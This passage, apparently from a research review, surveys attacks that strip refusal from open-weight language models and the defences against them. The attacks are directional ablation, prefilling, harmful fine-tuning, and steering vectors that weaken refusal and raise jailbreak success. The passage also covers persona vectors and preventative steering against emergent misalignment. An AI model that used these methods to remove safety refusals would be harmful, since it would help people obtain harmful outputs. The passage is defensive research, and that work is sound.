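|---|---|---|
| Refusal score before ablation | 10.03 → 10.24 | 7.12 → 7.20 |
| Refusal score after ablation | 5.69 → 7.85 | −16.01 → −1.31 |
| MMLU (%) | 69.1 → 68.8 | 74.1 → 69.3 |
| GSM8K (%) | 70.2 → 68.8 | 56.2 → 33.6 |

The gain on Llama-3 is only 2.16 points, partly because ablation had lowered the undefended model's score by less than half. On Gemma-2 the gain is 14.70 points, but the score stays below zero, which Truong takes to mean that the attack still partly succeeds. Gemma-2 also lost two fifths of its arithmetic accuracy. Truong attributes this loss to the larger edit, which replaced four directions in each matrix instead of one.

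These scores are hard to translate into an estimate of risk. Truong reports a HarmBench attack success rate of 1% for both defended models, but the undefended models score only 2%, so these rates were probably measured before ablation. The method also protects only models whose original weights have never been public, since an attacker could otherwise edit those.

A related defence plants a decoy direction for the attacker to find. Young reports that such decoys cut the success rate of one automated attack on Llama-3 8B from 88.7% to 18%.

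### Removing the average difference

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, argue that earlier defences leave harmful and harmless prompts far apart in the space of hidden states, so an opponent can always calculate a new direction. Their own method reduces the gap. It works on each prompt's component along the difference-in-means direction, and the quantity to reduce is

separability = (mean component on harmful prompts − mean component on harmless prompts)² / (variance on harmful prompts + variance on harmless prompts)

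If the means are 4 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the separability is 9. If training moves the means to 2.1 and 2.0 and raises both variances to 1, the separability falls to 0.005. Because the formula divides by the variances, training can't lower the separability just by shrinking all the hidden states.

At each step, the training picks the prompts that are currently easiest to tell apart, recalculates the direction, and adjusts a LoRA adapter to make them harder to tell apart. To preserve the model's behaviour, three more losses reward its original refusals, its original answers to harmless requests, and refusals that follow a prefilled, compliant opening.

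The separability loss matters most. Removing it from the defense raised Qwen2.5 7B's harm score after ablation of the refusal direction from 0.052 to 0.381, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### How refusal can remain

INSEP leaves harmful and harmless prompts linearly separable, but not along the difference-in-means direction, which is the one ablation uses. In Llama-3.2 1B before training, a random harmful prompt had a larger component along that direction than a random harmless one 99.7% of the time. After training, this fell to 48.8%, which is about chance. Along the direction that best separates the two sets, it fell only from 100% to 99.9%.

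A two-dimensional toy model shows how this is possible. Suppose harmless prompts have hidden states (t, t) and harmful ones (t + 0.2, t), where t varies from −5 to 5 with the wording. The difference in means is (0.2, 0), so the direction lies along the first coordinate. A harmful prompt has a higher first coordinate than a harmless one only about 52% of the time, because the variation in t is much larger than the 0.2 gap. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives 0.2 for every harmful prompt and 0 for every harmless one, which separates them perfectly.

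The overlap alone doesn't guarantee that refusal survives. In the toy model, deleting the first coordinate would make harmful and harmless prompts identical. A real network can also use patterns that averages miss. If a component were 3 or −3 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, both averages could be 0, yet an MLP could still trigger a refusal whenever the value was far from 0. Brugere and colleagues infer that refusal in their models depends on a structure that ablation doesn't remove, but they have not identified it.

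They did check that an attacker can't defeat the defense by ablating the best separating direction instead. On the undefended model, ablating that direction raised the harm score from 0.08 to 0.40, less than the 0.54 from ablating the difference in means. On the defended model, the two edits gave scores of 0.036 and 0.032. The best separating direction already exists at the undefended model's first layer, before the model has computed anything about refusal, so it probably reflects the prompt's topic.

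### Seven defences against five attacks

Brugere and colleagues tested INSEP and six other defences against five attacks, using eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the attacks edit the weights to remove one or more estimated directions, and one of these four searches automatically for the best edit. The fifth attack is prefilling. Three of the other defences were ReFAT, refusal aliases and circuit breakers. The remaining three were ART, which also trains the model to keep refusing without the direction; latent adversarial training, which trains the model against disturbances of its hidden states; and Booster, which defends against harmful fine-tuning.

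A classifier trained on StrongREJECT scored the harm in each answer from 0 to 1, so the results are average scores and not ASRs. To avoid rewarding broken models, the team combined harm with other measures:

rating = (1 − harm) × lowest of (coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × share of MMLU accuracy kept

Directness is the share of answers that address the question. The table gives averages over the models, with refusal aliases tested on only seven.

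| Defence | Harm, five attacks | Harm, ablation | Rating | Rating under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.080 | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| Refusal aliases | 0.162 | 0.126 | 0.378 | 0.326 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.225 | 0.436 | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.308 | 0.281 | 0.563 | 0.323 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.368 | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.353 | 0.474 | 0.225 |
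| None | 0.499 | 0.455 | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.643 | 0.391 | 0.230 |

INSEP lowered MMLU accuracy by 3.3 to 3.8 points in four of the eight models and didn't lower it in the other four. It increased over-refusal in every model, most in Microsoft's Phi-4, where the rate rose from 10.3% to 21.7%. Its protection was weakest on Mistral 7B, where the harm score averaged about 0.30 over the five attacks.

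Refusal aliases came second on harm but last on the overall rating, because several of the defended models barely worked. Gemma-2 2B, for example, gave a direct answer to only 17% of prompts. Truong had tuned the method for each model, whereas this comparison used default settings. When Brugere and colleagues tried 100 versions of the method on Qwen2.5 7B, the best one they listed scored 0.743 on the overall rating, up from 0.416.

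In a retest by Brugere and colleagues, ReFAT did worse than no defence, which contradicts the results of Yu and colleagues. Brugere and colleagues had to rebuild ReFAT from its published description, trained it on different data, and ran each attack at the layer where it worked best. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, so the retest is stronger evidence that ReFAT's success is hard to reproduce than that the original models were weak.

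The comparison favours INSEP in some ways, since its designers also designed the rating and its training includes prefilling. But leaving prefilling out hardly changes the result. INSEP then scores 0.789 and the next defence 0.540. Tuning the rival defences didn't close the gap on Qwen2.5 7B either, where the best of them reached 0.763 and untuned INSEP reached 0.864.

### Opponents who know the defence or can fine-tune

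In most of these tests, the attacker recalculates the attack on the defended model but otherwise ignores the defence. A better-informed attacker would target what the defence leaves uncovered. For example, INSEP normally acts on the last token of the prompt, so Brugere and colleagues also let the attack use earlier tokens. The worst-case harm score on Llama-3.2 1B then reached 0.328, compared with 0.795 for the undefended model. Training INSEP on the last five tokens lowered the score to 0.133.

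That is the closest any of the four defences has come to being tested against an attacker who knows how it works. Brugere and colleagues did not test attacks that optimise a direction directly on the defended model, and their attacks mostly used prompts from the same public collections as INSEP's training. In one check with separate prompts, the harm score was still only 0.033. Truong tried a single attack and thinks non-linear or repeated searches might find the hidden signal.

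Fine-tuning has defeated every one of these defences that has been tested against it. Brugere and colleagues put Llama-3.2 1B through 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning and measured a harm score of 0.727 with no defence, 0.717 with INSEP, 0.716 with refusal aliases and 0.769 with ReFAT.

| Defence | Attack recalculated on the defended model | Attack aimed at the defence's gaps | Harmful fine-tuning |
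|---|---|---|---|
| ReFAT | Yes, in the retest | No | No protection |
| Backup pathways | Yes | Partly, by disabling the backups | Not in the main experiments |
| Refusal aliases | Yes | No | No protection |
| INSEP | Yes | Partly, by using other tokens | No protection |

Brugere and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their main comparison because it doesn't distinguish one defence from another. That may be the paper's most important finding for a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, because it means these defences block the easiest way of removing refusal but not fine-tuning, the next easiest.

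Conversely, defences against fine-tuning mostly fail to stop ablation. Young cites a test on Llama-3.1 8B in which repeated attempts at ablation succeeded 79% to 98% of the time against such defences, and 99% of the time without them.

### Safety that starts in pretraining

A developer can also build safety into the pretraining data, which might spread it more widely through the network than later training does. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested this on public versions of SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The versions differ in which safety ingredients their developers had used:

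- filtering, which keeps only text that a classifier rates as safe
- rephrasing, which rewrites unsafe text as educational or cautionary material
- tags that mark text as harmful or safe
- dialogues in which the model refuses

Researchers removed a direction from each model version's hidden states and counted refusals on 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. Filtering alone gave little protection. Filtering with rephrasing produced the most refusals before the edit, but many disappeared afterwards. Adding tags preserved most refusals, and adding refusal dialogues also helped. The version that combined all four methods changed least.

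Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that training on refusals alone is fragile, but none of the SmolLM2 versions isolates that ingredient. The edit may also have been weak. Before looking for a direction, the team centred the harmful and harmless prompts each on their own average, which removes the difference between the averages that other studies use. Qwen3 14B lost no refusals in their test, while in the comparison by Brugere and colleagues ablation left the same model with a harm score of 0.647. The ranking of ingredients is therefore tentative and worth testing in larger models and with stronger attacks, including fine-tuning, which this study did not try.

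### Are newer models harder to edit?

If developers had applied these lessons, newer open-weight models should keep refusing after being edited more often than their predecessors do. Young compared five pairs of releases on 972 harmful prompts, using the same effort to search for edits to each model and keeping the prompts out of that search. Some edits removed estimated directions, and another optimised the weights without estimating a direction. The table shows how much more often the newer model refused, in percentage points.

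| Older and newer model | Unedited | After direction removal | After optimised edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, Qwen3.8 27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2 27B, Gemma-4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2 32B, Olmo-3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3.5 4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

There is no general trend. In the smaller Qwen pair, the newer model's advantage after direction removal is about the same as before any edit, so it started out more cautious but was not clearly harder to change. Olmo-3.1 resisted direction removal much better than OLMo-2, but the optimised edit erased that advantage. The direction-removal result is the only difference between the edited models that held up under both of Young's methods of accounting for chance variation between runs.

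The comparison also depends on the choice of prompts. Gemma-4's small advantage over Gemma-2 after direction removal came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code that Young had compiled. On the public test sets, its refusal rate was 6.8 percentage points lower than Gemma-2's.

How many refusals remain also depends on how hard someone tries to remove them. After Young's most successful edit, Qwen3.8 27B still refused 14.0% of the harmful prompts, but a version someone else had already published refused only 1.4%. For Olmo-3.1, the figures were 10.8% and 0.7%.

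## Steering for harmless purposes that weakens refusal

Steering a model for a harmless purpose can accidentally weaken refusal, just as harmless fine-tuning can. A developer who wants shorter answers or valid code might add a steering vector instead of retraining the model, expecting everything else to stay the same. Several studies from 2026 found that such vectors make models answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. The studies differ on the cause. Knowing it would let developers screen out dangerous vectors before using them.

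### Random directions and harmless features

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested steering with random vectors. They drew 1,000 for each model and added them, one at a time, to the hidden states of every token while the model answered the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Without steering, the models never gave a harmful answer. With a random vector, Llama-3.1 8B gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 3.8% of the time. Across all the models and prompts tested, the rate ranged from 1% to 13%.

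The judge counted incoherent answers as safe, so garbled text doesn't explain these figures. People checked 100 answers that the judge had flagged and confirmed 94 of them. At the steering strength used, Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell by less than 1%, so a capability test would not have revealed a problem. The risk varied widely by subject. In Llama, random steering produced harmful answers to 13% of requests about fraud and deception but 0.1% of requests for sexual content.

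Korznikov and colleagues then tested directions with known meanings, which they took from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a network that decomposes hidden states into many features, few of them active at once. Each feature has its own direction and usually a label describing the text that activates it, so developers can use it as a ready-made steering vector. The team used 1,000 features of Llama-3.1 8B from an SAE built by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models. Steering with these features also produced harmful answers 4.6% of the time.

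The matching averages slightly understate the features' effect, because the SAE covers a later layer than the one used for random vectors, and steering tends to do less damage in later layers. At the same layer and strength, on a single request, the features caused harmful answers 1 to 4 percentage points more often than random vectors. The most damaging features had harmless-sounding labels, such as "brand identity" and "providing a list of options".

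In the paper's text, 817 of the 1,000 features unlocked at least one of the 100 harmful requests and 353 unlocked at least five, but a figure caption gives 668 for at least five. The lower count is more plausible because features unlocked an average of 4.6 requests each. If 668 features had each unlocked five or more, those features would have averaged fewer than seven, yet several unlocked between 25 and 35. Among random vectors with the same average, 387 in 1,000 unlocked at least five requests, which is close to 353.

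No single feature made the model comply with more than 35 harmful requests, and a feature that worked on one category of harm often failed on others. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a steering service can't find dangerous features by testing each one on a few harmful prompts. They also steered Llama through Goodfire's public service, using the "brand identity" feature at its default strength, and obtained a scam email and other harmful text.

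Random vectors that each cause narrow failures can have a broader effect when combined. On average, the combined vectors led to about four times as much harmful compliance as ordinary random steering. In Falcon3 7B, the rate rose from 5.7% to 63.4%, but in Qwen2.5 32B the combined vector led to less harmful compliance than random ones.

### Steering towards ordinary traits

Developers rarely steer at random. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy, openness and a tendency to hallucinate. Some of the traits are undesirable, but none is about refusal. They used contrastive activation addition, which computes each vector as the difference between the model's average activations on multiple-choice answers that show a trait and on answers that show its opposite.

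They steered six models towards and away from each trait and measured the attack success rate (ASR) on JailbreakBench. Each model received the requests in plain form and in two simple jailbreak templates. Prefix injection adds an instruction to open with an agreeable sentence, and refusal suppression adds an instruction not to use the usual language of refusal. On plain requests, steering typically changed the ASR by less than 15 percentage points. With a template, the changes were much larger, with an increase of 57 points in one case and a decrease of 50 in another.

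A trait's meaning poorly predicted how steering towards it would change the ASR. Steering towards sycophancy raised the ASR, as one might expect, but steering towards cooperation with other AI systems lowered it. The cosine similarity between a trait's vector and the refusal direction was a much better predictor. Li and colleagues compared this similarity with the change in ASR per unit of steering strength for each vector. A negative correlation means that vectors pointing against the refusal direction raised the ASR. The last column of the table shows how much the average change in ASR shrank when the team removed each vector's component along the refusal direction.

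| Model | Correlation, plain requests | Correlation, prefix injection | Correlation, refusal suppression | Reduction after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.82 | 0.15 | −0.94 | 11% |
| Llama-2 7B | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.97 | 25% |
| Gemma 7B | −0.92 | −0.93 | −0.80 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.96 | −0.92 | −0.94 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −0.78 | −0.95 | −0.99 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −0.92 | −0.94 | −0.96 | 19% |

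Li and colleagues present the smallest model as an exception because of its result under prefix injection. But it fits the pattern on the other two kinds of prompt, so the exception may have more to do with that template than with the model's size. Each correlation is based on only nine vectors.

Under prefix injection, overlap with the refusal direction accounts for 85% to 91% of the variation between vectors in the five larger models, but removing the overlap eliminates no more than a quarter of the effect. This suggests that the component along the refusal direction is not the main cause. Vectors that oppose the refusal direction probably also tend to contain something else that weakens refusal, and the cosine similarity partly reflects its presence.

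The same overlap affected how often harmless requests were refused. A self-awareness vector, which points against the refusal direction, reduced these false refusals. They increased sharply with a vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which points along the refusal direction. A vector that appears to make a model safer may therefore only make it refuse more requests, whether or not they are harmful.

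### Compliance, output format and the first few words

A vector can also target how a model answers. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) derived two such vectors from harmless instructions. One makes the model more compliant, and the other makes it answer in JSON, a text format that programs can read. Both had the intended effect. In Gemma 7B, for instance, the compliance vector reduced refusals of harmless instructions from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON from 69% to 81%.

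Both vectors also weakened refusal. On plain HarmBench requests, compliance steering raised Llama-3 8B's ASR from 2% to 38.5%. This is not very surprising, since the vector is the reverse of one that separates refusals from compliant answers. The JSON vector has no obvious connection with refusal, which makes it a better test, and it raised Llama-2 7B's ASR from 0% to 11.5%.

Steering also helped attackers who could not see or change the vector. An automated jailbreak that keeps rewriting its prompt succeeded 77% of the time against the unsteered Llama-2 7B, 88.75% against the JSON-steered version and 95% against the compliance-steered version. Two other automated attacks also succeeded more often with steering, but Xiong and colleagues tried those on only 50 requests, and the smallest increase, from 10% to 14%, is only two requests.

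The measured damage depends partly on the judge. On harmful prompts from another collection, SorryBench, compliance steering reduced Llama-3 8B's refusal rate from 25% to 11% according to one judge and from 86% to 30% according to another. JSON steering changed that model's refusal rate by only two or three points under either judge.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the weakened refusal to changes in the first few words of the answer. Refusal training mostly affects how an answer begins, and the rest tends to follow, so a vector that makes "Sure" or an opening brace more likely can prevent a refusal without changing what the model has learned about harm. As evidence, they found that the next-token probabilities of steered and unsteered models differed most at the first few tokens, especially on harmful requests.

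That evidence fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. A JSON vector is supposed to change the first token, so a large difference there would appear even if refusal failed for another reason. Korznikov and colleagues' outputs also count against the explanation, because a cautious opening was evidently not enough to keep the answer safe. Their steered model often began with a disclaimer and then complied, in one case saying it would not write the scam email and then writing it.

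Xiong and colleagues offer a second explanation, that steering makes the model represent harmful requests more like harmless ones. With either vector, about 60% of harmful prompts moved to the harmless side of a two-dimensional t-SNE map of hidden states from a late layer. They treat this as an illustration only, because t-SNE distorts distances.

Developers can easily miss the damage if they test only plain requests. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, used five methods, including a rank-one form of ReFT, to make models with up to 8 billion parameters refuse fewer innocent questions. All five methods worked, and the steered models kept their general abilities and still largely refused plain harmful requests. But the models became substantially easier to jailbreak, even when the researchers designed the steering to preserve proper refusals. One of the methods makes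 the steering vector perpendicular to a separate direction for refusing truly harmful requests, so the result is a further sign that avoiding one known refusal direction is not enough.

### Does overlap with the refusal direction explain the damage?

Korznikov and colleagues considered the same explanation as Li and colleagues but rejected it. They compared the 30 most damaging SAE features with the refusal direction and found an average cosine similarity of 0.027, meaning they were nearly perpendicular to it on average. They concluded that steering must interfere with refusal in some more complicated way. However, the two experiments differed in nearly every respect.

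| | Korznikov and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors | Random directions and SAE features | Nine trait vectors |
| Strength | A fixed fraction of the average hidden state's length | Up to 1.5 times the trait vector's own length |
| Requests | Plain | Plain and in two jailbreak templates |
| ASR without steering | Zero | Above zero in many cases |
| Models compared with the refusal direction | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-2, Gemma and four Qwen2.5 models |
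| Vectors compared with the refusal direction | The 30 most damaging features | All vectors, damaging or protective |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of vectors. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, such as Llama-3.1 8B's, the cosine similarity between a random vector and any fixed direction is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Random vectors therefore barely overlap with the refusal direction, and the SAE features overlapped with it about as little, so overlap can't explain differences between these vectors. Overlap varies much more among trait vectors, so its effect can show up there.

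The choice of prompts also affects what a study can detect. If a model answers no harmful requests without steering, a vector that strengthens refusal can't lower the rate any further. Li and colleagues could observe both weaker and stronger refusal, but Korznikov and colleagues could observe only weaker refusal. Even if half of all random vectors slightly strengthened refusal, the results in *The Rogue Scalpel* would not show it.

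The difference in strength is harder to assess. Korznikov and colleagues used vectors between half and three quarters as long as an average hidden state in their main tests, but Li and colleagues don't report the length of their vectors relative to hidden states. Li and colleagues describe general performance as virtually unchanged, but in their own table, Qwen2.5 7B's MMLU score changes by as much as 12.3 points, so some of their vectors may also have disturbed the model broadly.

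Adding a long vector could weaken refusal even if the vector is perpendicular to the refusal direction. Suppose a hidden state has length 1 and the added vector has length 0.75 and is perpendicular to that state. The sum has length √(1² + 0.75²) = 1.25. A normalisation step before each later layer scales the sum back to a standard length, which shrinks the original state, including its component along the refusal direction, to 1/1.25, or 80%, of its former size. Neither team tested whether this happens. If it does, Korznikov and colleagues could be wrong to rule out the refusal direction even though their cosine similarities are correct.

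*Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026), a follow-up by two members of the team behind the trait experiments, suggests that models differ as well. Li and Kasneci steered three models towards and away from three traits. In two Qwen2.5 models, reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect on safety, as it should if overlap were the whole explanation. But in Llama-3.1 8B, the model also used in the SAE experiments, steering strongly in either direction made most of the attacks more successful.

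The evidence so far fits two causes acting together. Steering with a vector that points against the refusal direction weakens refusal, and strong enough steering in almost any direction can weaken it too. An experiment could separate these causes by adding and subtracting trait vectors, SAE features and random vectors of equal length in the same model, and testing each change on the same plain and disguised requests. It could then repeat every run while holding the component along the refusal direction at its unsteered value in all later layers.

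If the refusals came back, steering would be weakening refusal by changing that component, even when the vector doesn't overlap with it at first. Otherwise, the cause would lie elsewhere. Yu and colleagues ran a similar experiment on jailbreak prompts and found that resetting the component weakened the attacks.

Until someone runs this experiment for steering, a low cosine similarity with the refusal direction is not good evidence that a vector is safe, because the most damaging SAE features would all have passed that check.

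### Removing part of the steering vector

Li and colleagues' repair applies directional ablation to the steering vector instead of to the model's hidden states. It takes almost no compute, but it left at least three quarters of the average effect in place. They suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, and that later layers can convert a change perpendicular to r into one along r.

Li and Kasneci use the same operation but learn a separate direction to remove for each steering vector. They train this direction so that removing it makes the model as likely as possible to refuse harmful requests, subject to two constraints. The repaired vector must produce nearly the same text as the original on prompts about the trait, and it must not increase refusals of harmless prompts. The table shows the ASR in per cent, averaged over three traits and seven kinds of prompt, six of them jailbreaks.

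| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

Removing the learned direction also improved the worst results. In Llama-3.1 8B, the most damaging combination of trait and attack had an ASR of 51.2% with the original vector, 51.4% after removing the refusal direction, and 8.3% after removing the learned one. The repair also worked against the three jailbreaks that were not used in training.

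The repair mostly preserved the steering's intended effect. The repaired vectors had 105% of the original effect on the trait in Qwen2.5 7B, 113% in Llama-3.1 8B and 88% in Qwen2.5 14B. False refusals on XSTest rose by at most about four points compared with the original vectors. The main drawback is that repairing each vector takes about 90 to 120 minutes on one high-end processor. This is manageable for a developer with a few vectors but expensive for a service offering thousands of features.

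Both limits were necessary. In a test on Llama-3.1 8B, removing both brought the ASR slightly below its unsteered level, but false refusals rose by 50 points and the steering no longer produced the trait.

Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a steering vector is separable from the useful part. Their method doesn't quite show this, because removing a learned direction can also add a component that the vector didn't have. In a toy example, the first coordinate is the trait and the second is refusal, so the vector (2, 0) has no refusal component to remove. Removing the direction (0.6, −0.8) leaves (1.28, 0.96). The method then restores the original length, which gives (1.6, 1.2), and this vector pushes towards refusal. Depending on the direction removed, the procedure can rotate a vector by any angle less than 90 degrees. It is therefore closer to training a new steering vector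 near the old one than to cutting out a harmful part.

This freedom may help explain why the repaired vectors made both Qwen models safer than they were without steering. It can't be the whole reason, though, because Li and Kasneci found that reversing the repaired vectors also made most attacks on those models less successful. If the vectors had simply pushed the models towards refusal, reversing them would have pushed the models away from it. Some attacks may depend on the model being in its normal state, so that almost any disturbance makes them fail. For example, an unrepaired vector for shorter answers cut the success rate of one attack on Qwen2.5 7B by 20.9 points, even though it raised the average ASR by 8 points.

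The learned directions for different traits partly overlap, with cosine similarities between 0.24 and 0.84, so a shared repair might be possible, which would take less work than learning one for each trait. Li and Kasneci averaged the directions for their three main traits and removed this average from a sycophancy vector that they had not used before. The original vector raised Qwen2.5 7B's average ASR by 10.6 points, and the repaired vector raised it by 4.7 points. A repair learned only for the sycophancy vector brought the ASR 5.5 points below the unsteered level.

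Developers can also change the data that a vector comes from. Xiong and colleagues rebuilt their compliance vector by adding harmful requests paired with refusals to the harmless instructions. In Llama-3 8B, the ASR on plain requests fell from 36% to 5%, close to the unsteered 4%, and the success rate of the automated jailbreak fell from 93% to 76%, close to the unsteered 73%. The new vector gave up little of the benefit, since the model refused 1% of harmless instructions, compared with none under the original vector and 2% without steering. This repair takes little effort and worked well, but the test covered one vector in one model, and Xiong and colleagues call it preliminary.

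Making a steering vector more effective doesn't necessarily make it safer. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) uses curvature analysis to identify and remove the "sharp" part of steering vectors, and the cleaned vectors steered better. But when the researchers reversed them to test whether they could undo refusal, Qwen2.5 7B gave less than a full refusal to 80% of requests, compared with 68% for the original vector, and Llama-3.1 8B to 40%, compared with 33%. With 50 requests for Qwen and 100 for Llama, these differences could be due to chance, but the results give no reason to expect that cleaning a vector limits its misuse.

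### Steering only the tokens that need it

All these repairs change the vector but still add it to every token. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, first released in April 2026) describes a method that leaves most tokens unedited. A simple classifier, trained to separate the hidden states of honest and dishonest answers, gives a direction for honesty and a boundary along it. During use, the method edits a token's hidden state only if its component along that direction falls below the boundary.

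One version of the edit moves the component to a fixed target on the honest side. The other reflects it across the boundary, so tokens furthest below the boundary move the most. Suppose the boundary is at 2 and two tokens have components of 0.5 and 2.5. Ordinary steering with a strength of 2 adds 2 to both, giving 2.5 and 4.5. Reflection changes 0.5 to 3.5 and leaves 2.5 unchanged because it is already above the boundary.

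Herbster and colleagues tested whether steering could restore honesty and compassion in Llama-3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B when a malicious system prompt told the model to be dishonest or dismissive. Ordinary steering and both selective versions, reflection and fixed-target, restored much of the lost behaviour. Ordinary steering also reduced scores on all three capability tests and made long conversations repetitive. Reflection preserved capabilities best and caused the least repetition. The fixed-target version did nearly as well, except that it reduced Llama's capabilities during honesty steering, because many neutral tokens fell near or below the boundary and the method edited them too.

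Selective steering also worked in situations it was not designed for. It raised Llama's honesty score on MASK, which tests whether a model lies under pressure, from 53.6% to 81.2% with the fixed target and to 75.5% with reflection.

These results make selective steering a plausible way to protect refusal, since the method can't directly damage a token it doesn't edit. But Herbster and colleagues didn't measure refusals or the ASR, and they list refusal as future work. The boundary separates honest text from dishonest text, so a harmful request could fall on either side. If its tokens fall below the boundary, they receive the full edit, as Llama's neutral tokens did.

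## Trait vectors that prevent or produce a change of character

The steering vectors described so far act while the model runs, so their side effects last as long as the vector is in use. A developer can instead add a vector only during fine-tuning and remove it before release, to stop the training from changing the model's character. A vector can also produce such a change. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model harmful in general, and adding a vector taken from that model can make a model without this fine-tuning behave in much the same way.

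### How researchers extract a persona vector

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. Each is a direction for a character trait, such as evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or hallucination (stating invented facts). Like the refusal direction, a persona vector is a difference in means, but it is computed from hidden states during two kinds of answer to the same questions rather than on two kinds of request.

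The method needs only a plain-language description of the trait, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. It has four steps:

1. Write system prompts that encourage the trait, and others that encourage its opposite.
2. Have the model answer a set of questions under both kinds of prompt.
3. Have a second model score the answers, and discard any that failed to show what the prompt asked for.
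4. Average the hidden states over all the tokens of each answer, average again over the answers in each group, and subtract:

v = mean over answers that show the trait − mean over answers that don't

*Persona Matters* (2026), which follows this method, uses 20 questions per trait and keeps an answer only if the judge gives it at least 50 out of 100 on both the trait and coherence. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies the same formula to 53 traits.

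The directions seem to exist long before anyone trains the model to be an assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) extracted persona vectors at successive stages of OLMo-3 7B's pretraining and found that even early ones could steer the finished model. Later training may change how strongly a model expresses a trait, but it doesn't seem to replace the direction.

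### Predicting what a training set will do

Chen and colleagues also use persona vectors to check training data before anyone trains on it, a use that Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, describe as screening by projection. The measure compares the answers in the training set with the answers the model would have given to the same prompts:

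projection difference = average component of the training answers along v − average component of the model's own answers along v

If the training answers average 3.5 along the sycophancy vector and the model's own answers to the same prompts average 1, the difference is 2.5, and training will probably make the model more sycophantic. Subtracting the model's own average matters because some prompts lead any model to flatter.

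A training set made of the model's own answers has a projection difference of about zero, so it shouldn't change any trait. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025), a model fine-tuned on such a set developed none of the three traits. However, projection difference can only predict changes in traits for which somebody has already made a vector.

### Adding a trait in order to prevent it

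In preventative steering, the developer adds the vector for the unwanted trait to the model's hidden states throughout fine-tuning, then removes it before releasing the model. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, explain that the added vector pushes the weights away from the trait, which cancels the training data's pressure towards it.

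In a toy model with one dimension, the original model's component along the trait is 0, and the training answers are most probable when it is 2. Training then changes the weights to supply whatever part of that difference the added vector doesn't.

| Added during training | Shift the weights learn | Component after the vector is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 |
| −2 | 4 | 4 |

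Without steering, the model acquires the trait. Adding the right amount of the trait during training leaves the model unchanged, and adding too much leaves it with less of the trait than it started with. Most surprisingly, subtracting the trait makes the final model worse (last row).

Real training is much messier, but experiments fit the last two rows. When Chen and Arditi applied preventative steering while training on ordinary medical data, which doesn't encourage any bad trait, sycophancy and hallucination fell from their starting levels to about zero. Drake and Eberstadt steered the opposite way, away from a harmful persona, throughout training on bad medical advice. The share of harmful answers to unrelated questions rose from about 19% to 28% in Qwen2.5 32B and from about 24% to 50% in the 7-billion-parameter version. Steering with random vectors of the same length didn't raise the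 share.

Another option is to penalise the trait, similar to what RefusalGuard does for refusal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues tried this and it failed, because the same trait emerged through other directions during training. A penalty blocks one direction but leaves the training pressure toward the trait in place, while preventative steering tries to remove that pressure.

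### Steering during training and during use

The more familiar approach is to fine-tune the model normally and subtract the persona vector whenever the model runs. The trait remains in the weights, so the subtraction has to counteract it at every token.

Chen and Arditi compared the two approaches on a task where the unwanted trait is hard to separate from what the model is meant to learn. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on 1,000 facts about events after its original training had ended, each rephrased as 20 short conversations. They expected this to make the model more willing to state things it doesn't know, because a new fact, like an invented one, is a statement the model would not have made before.

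Both approaches could bring hallucination back to its level before fine-tuning, a score of about 20 out of 100, but subtraction reduced the model's accuracy more. Fine-tuning had raised accuracy on questions about the new facts from 6% to 93%. Subtracting enough to remove the extra hallucination lowered it to 37%, whereas with preventative steering it was 79%. Subtraction also lowered the model's MMLU score substantially, while preventative steering left it intact.

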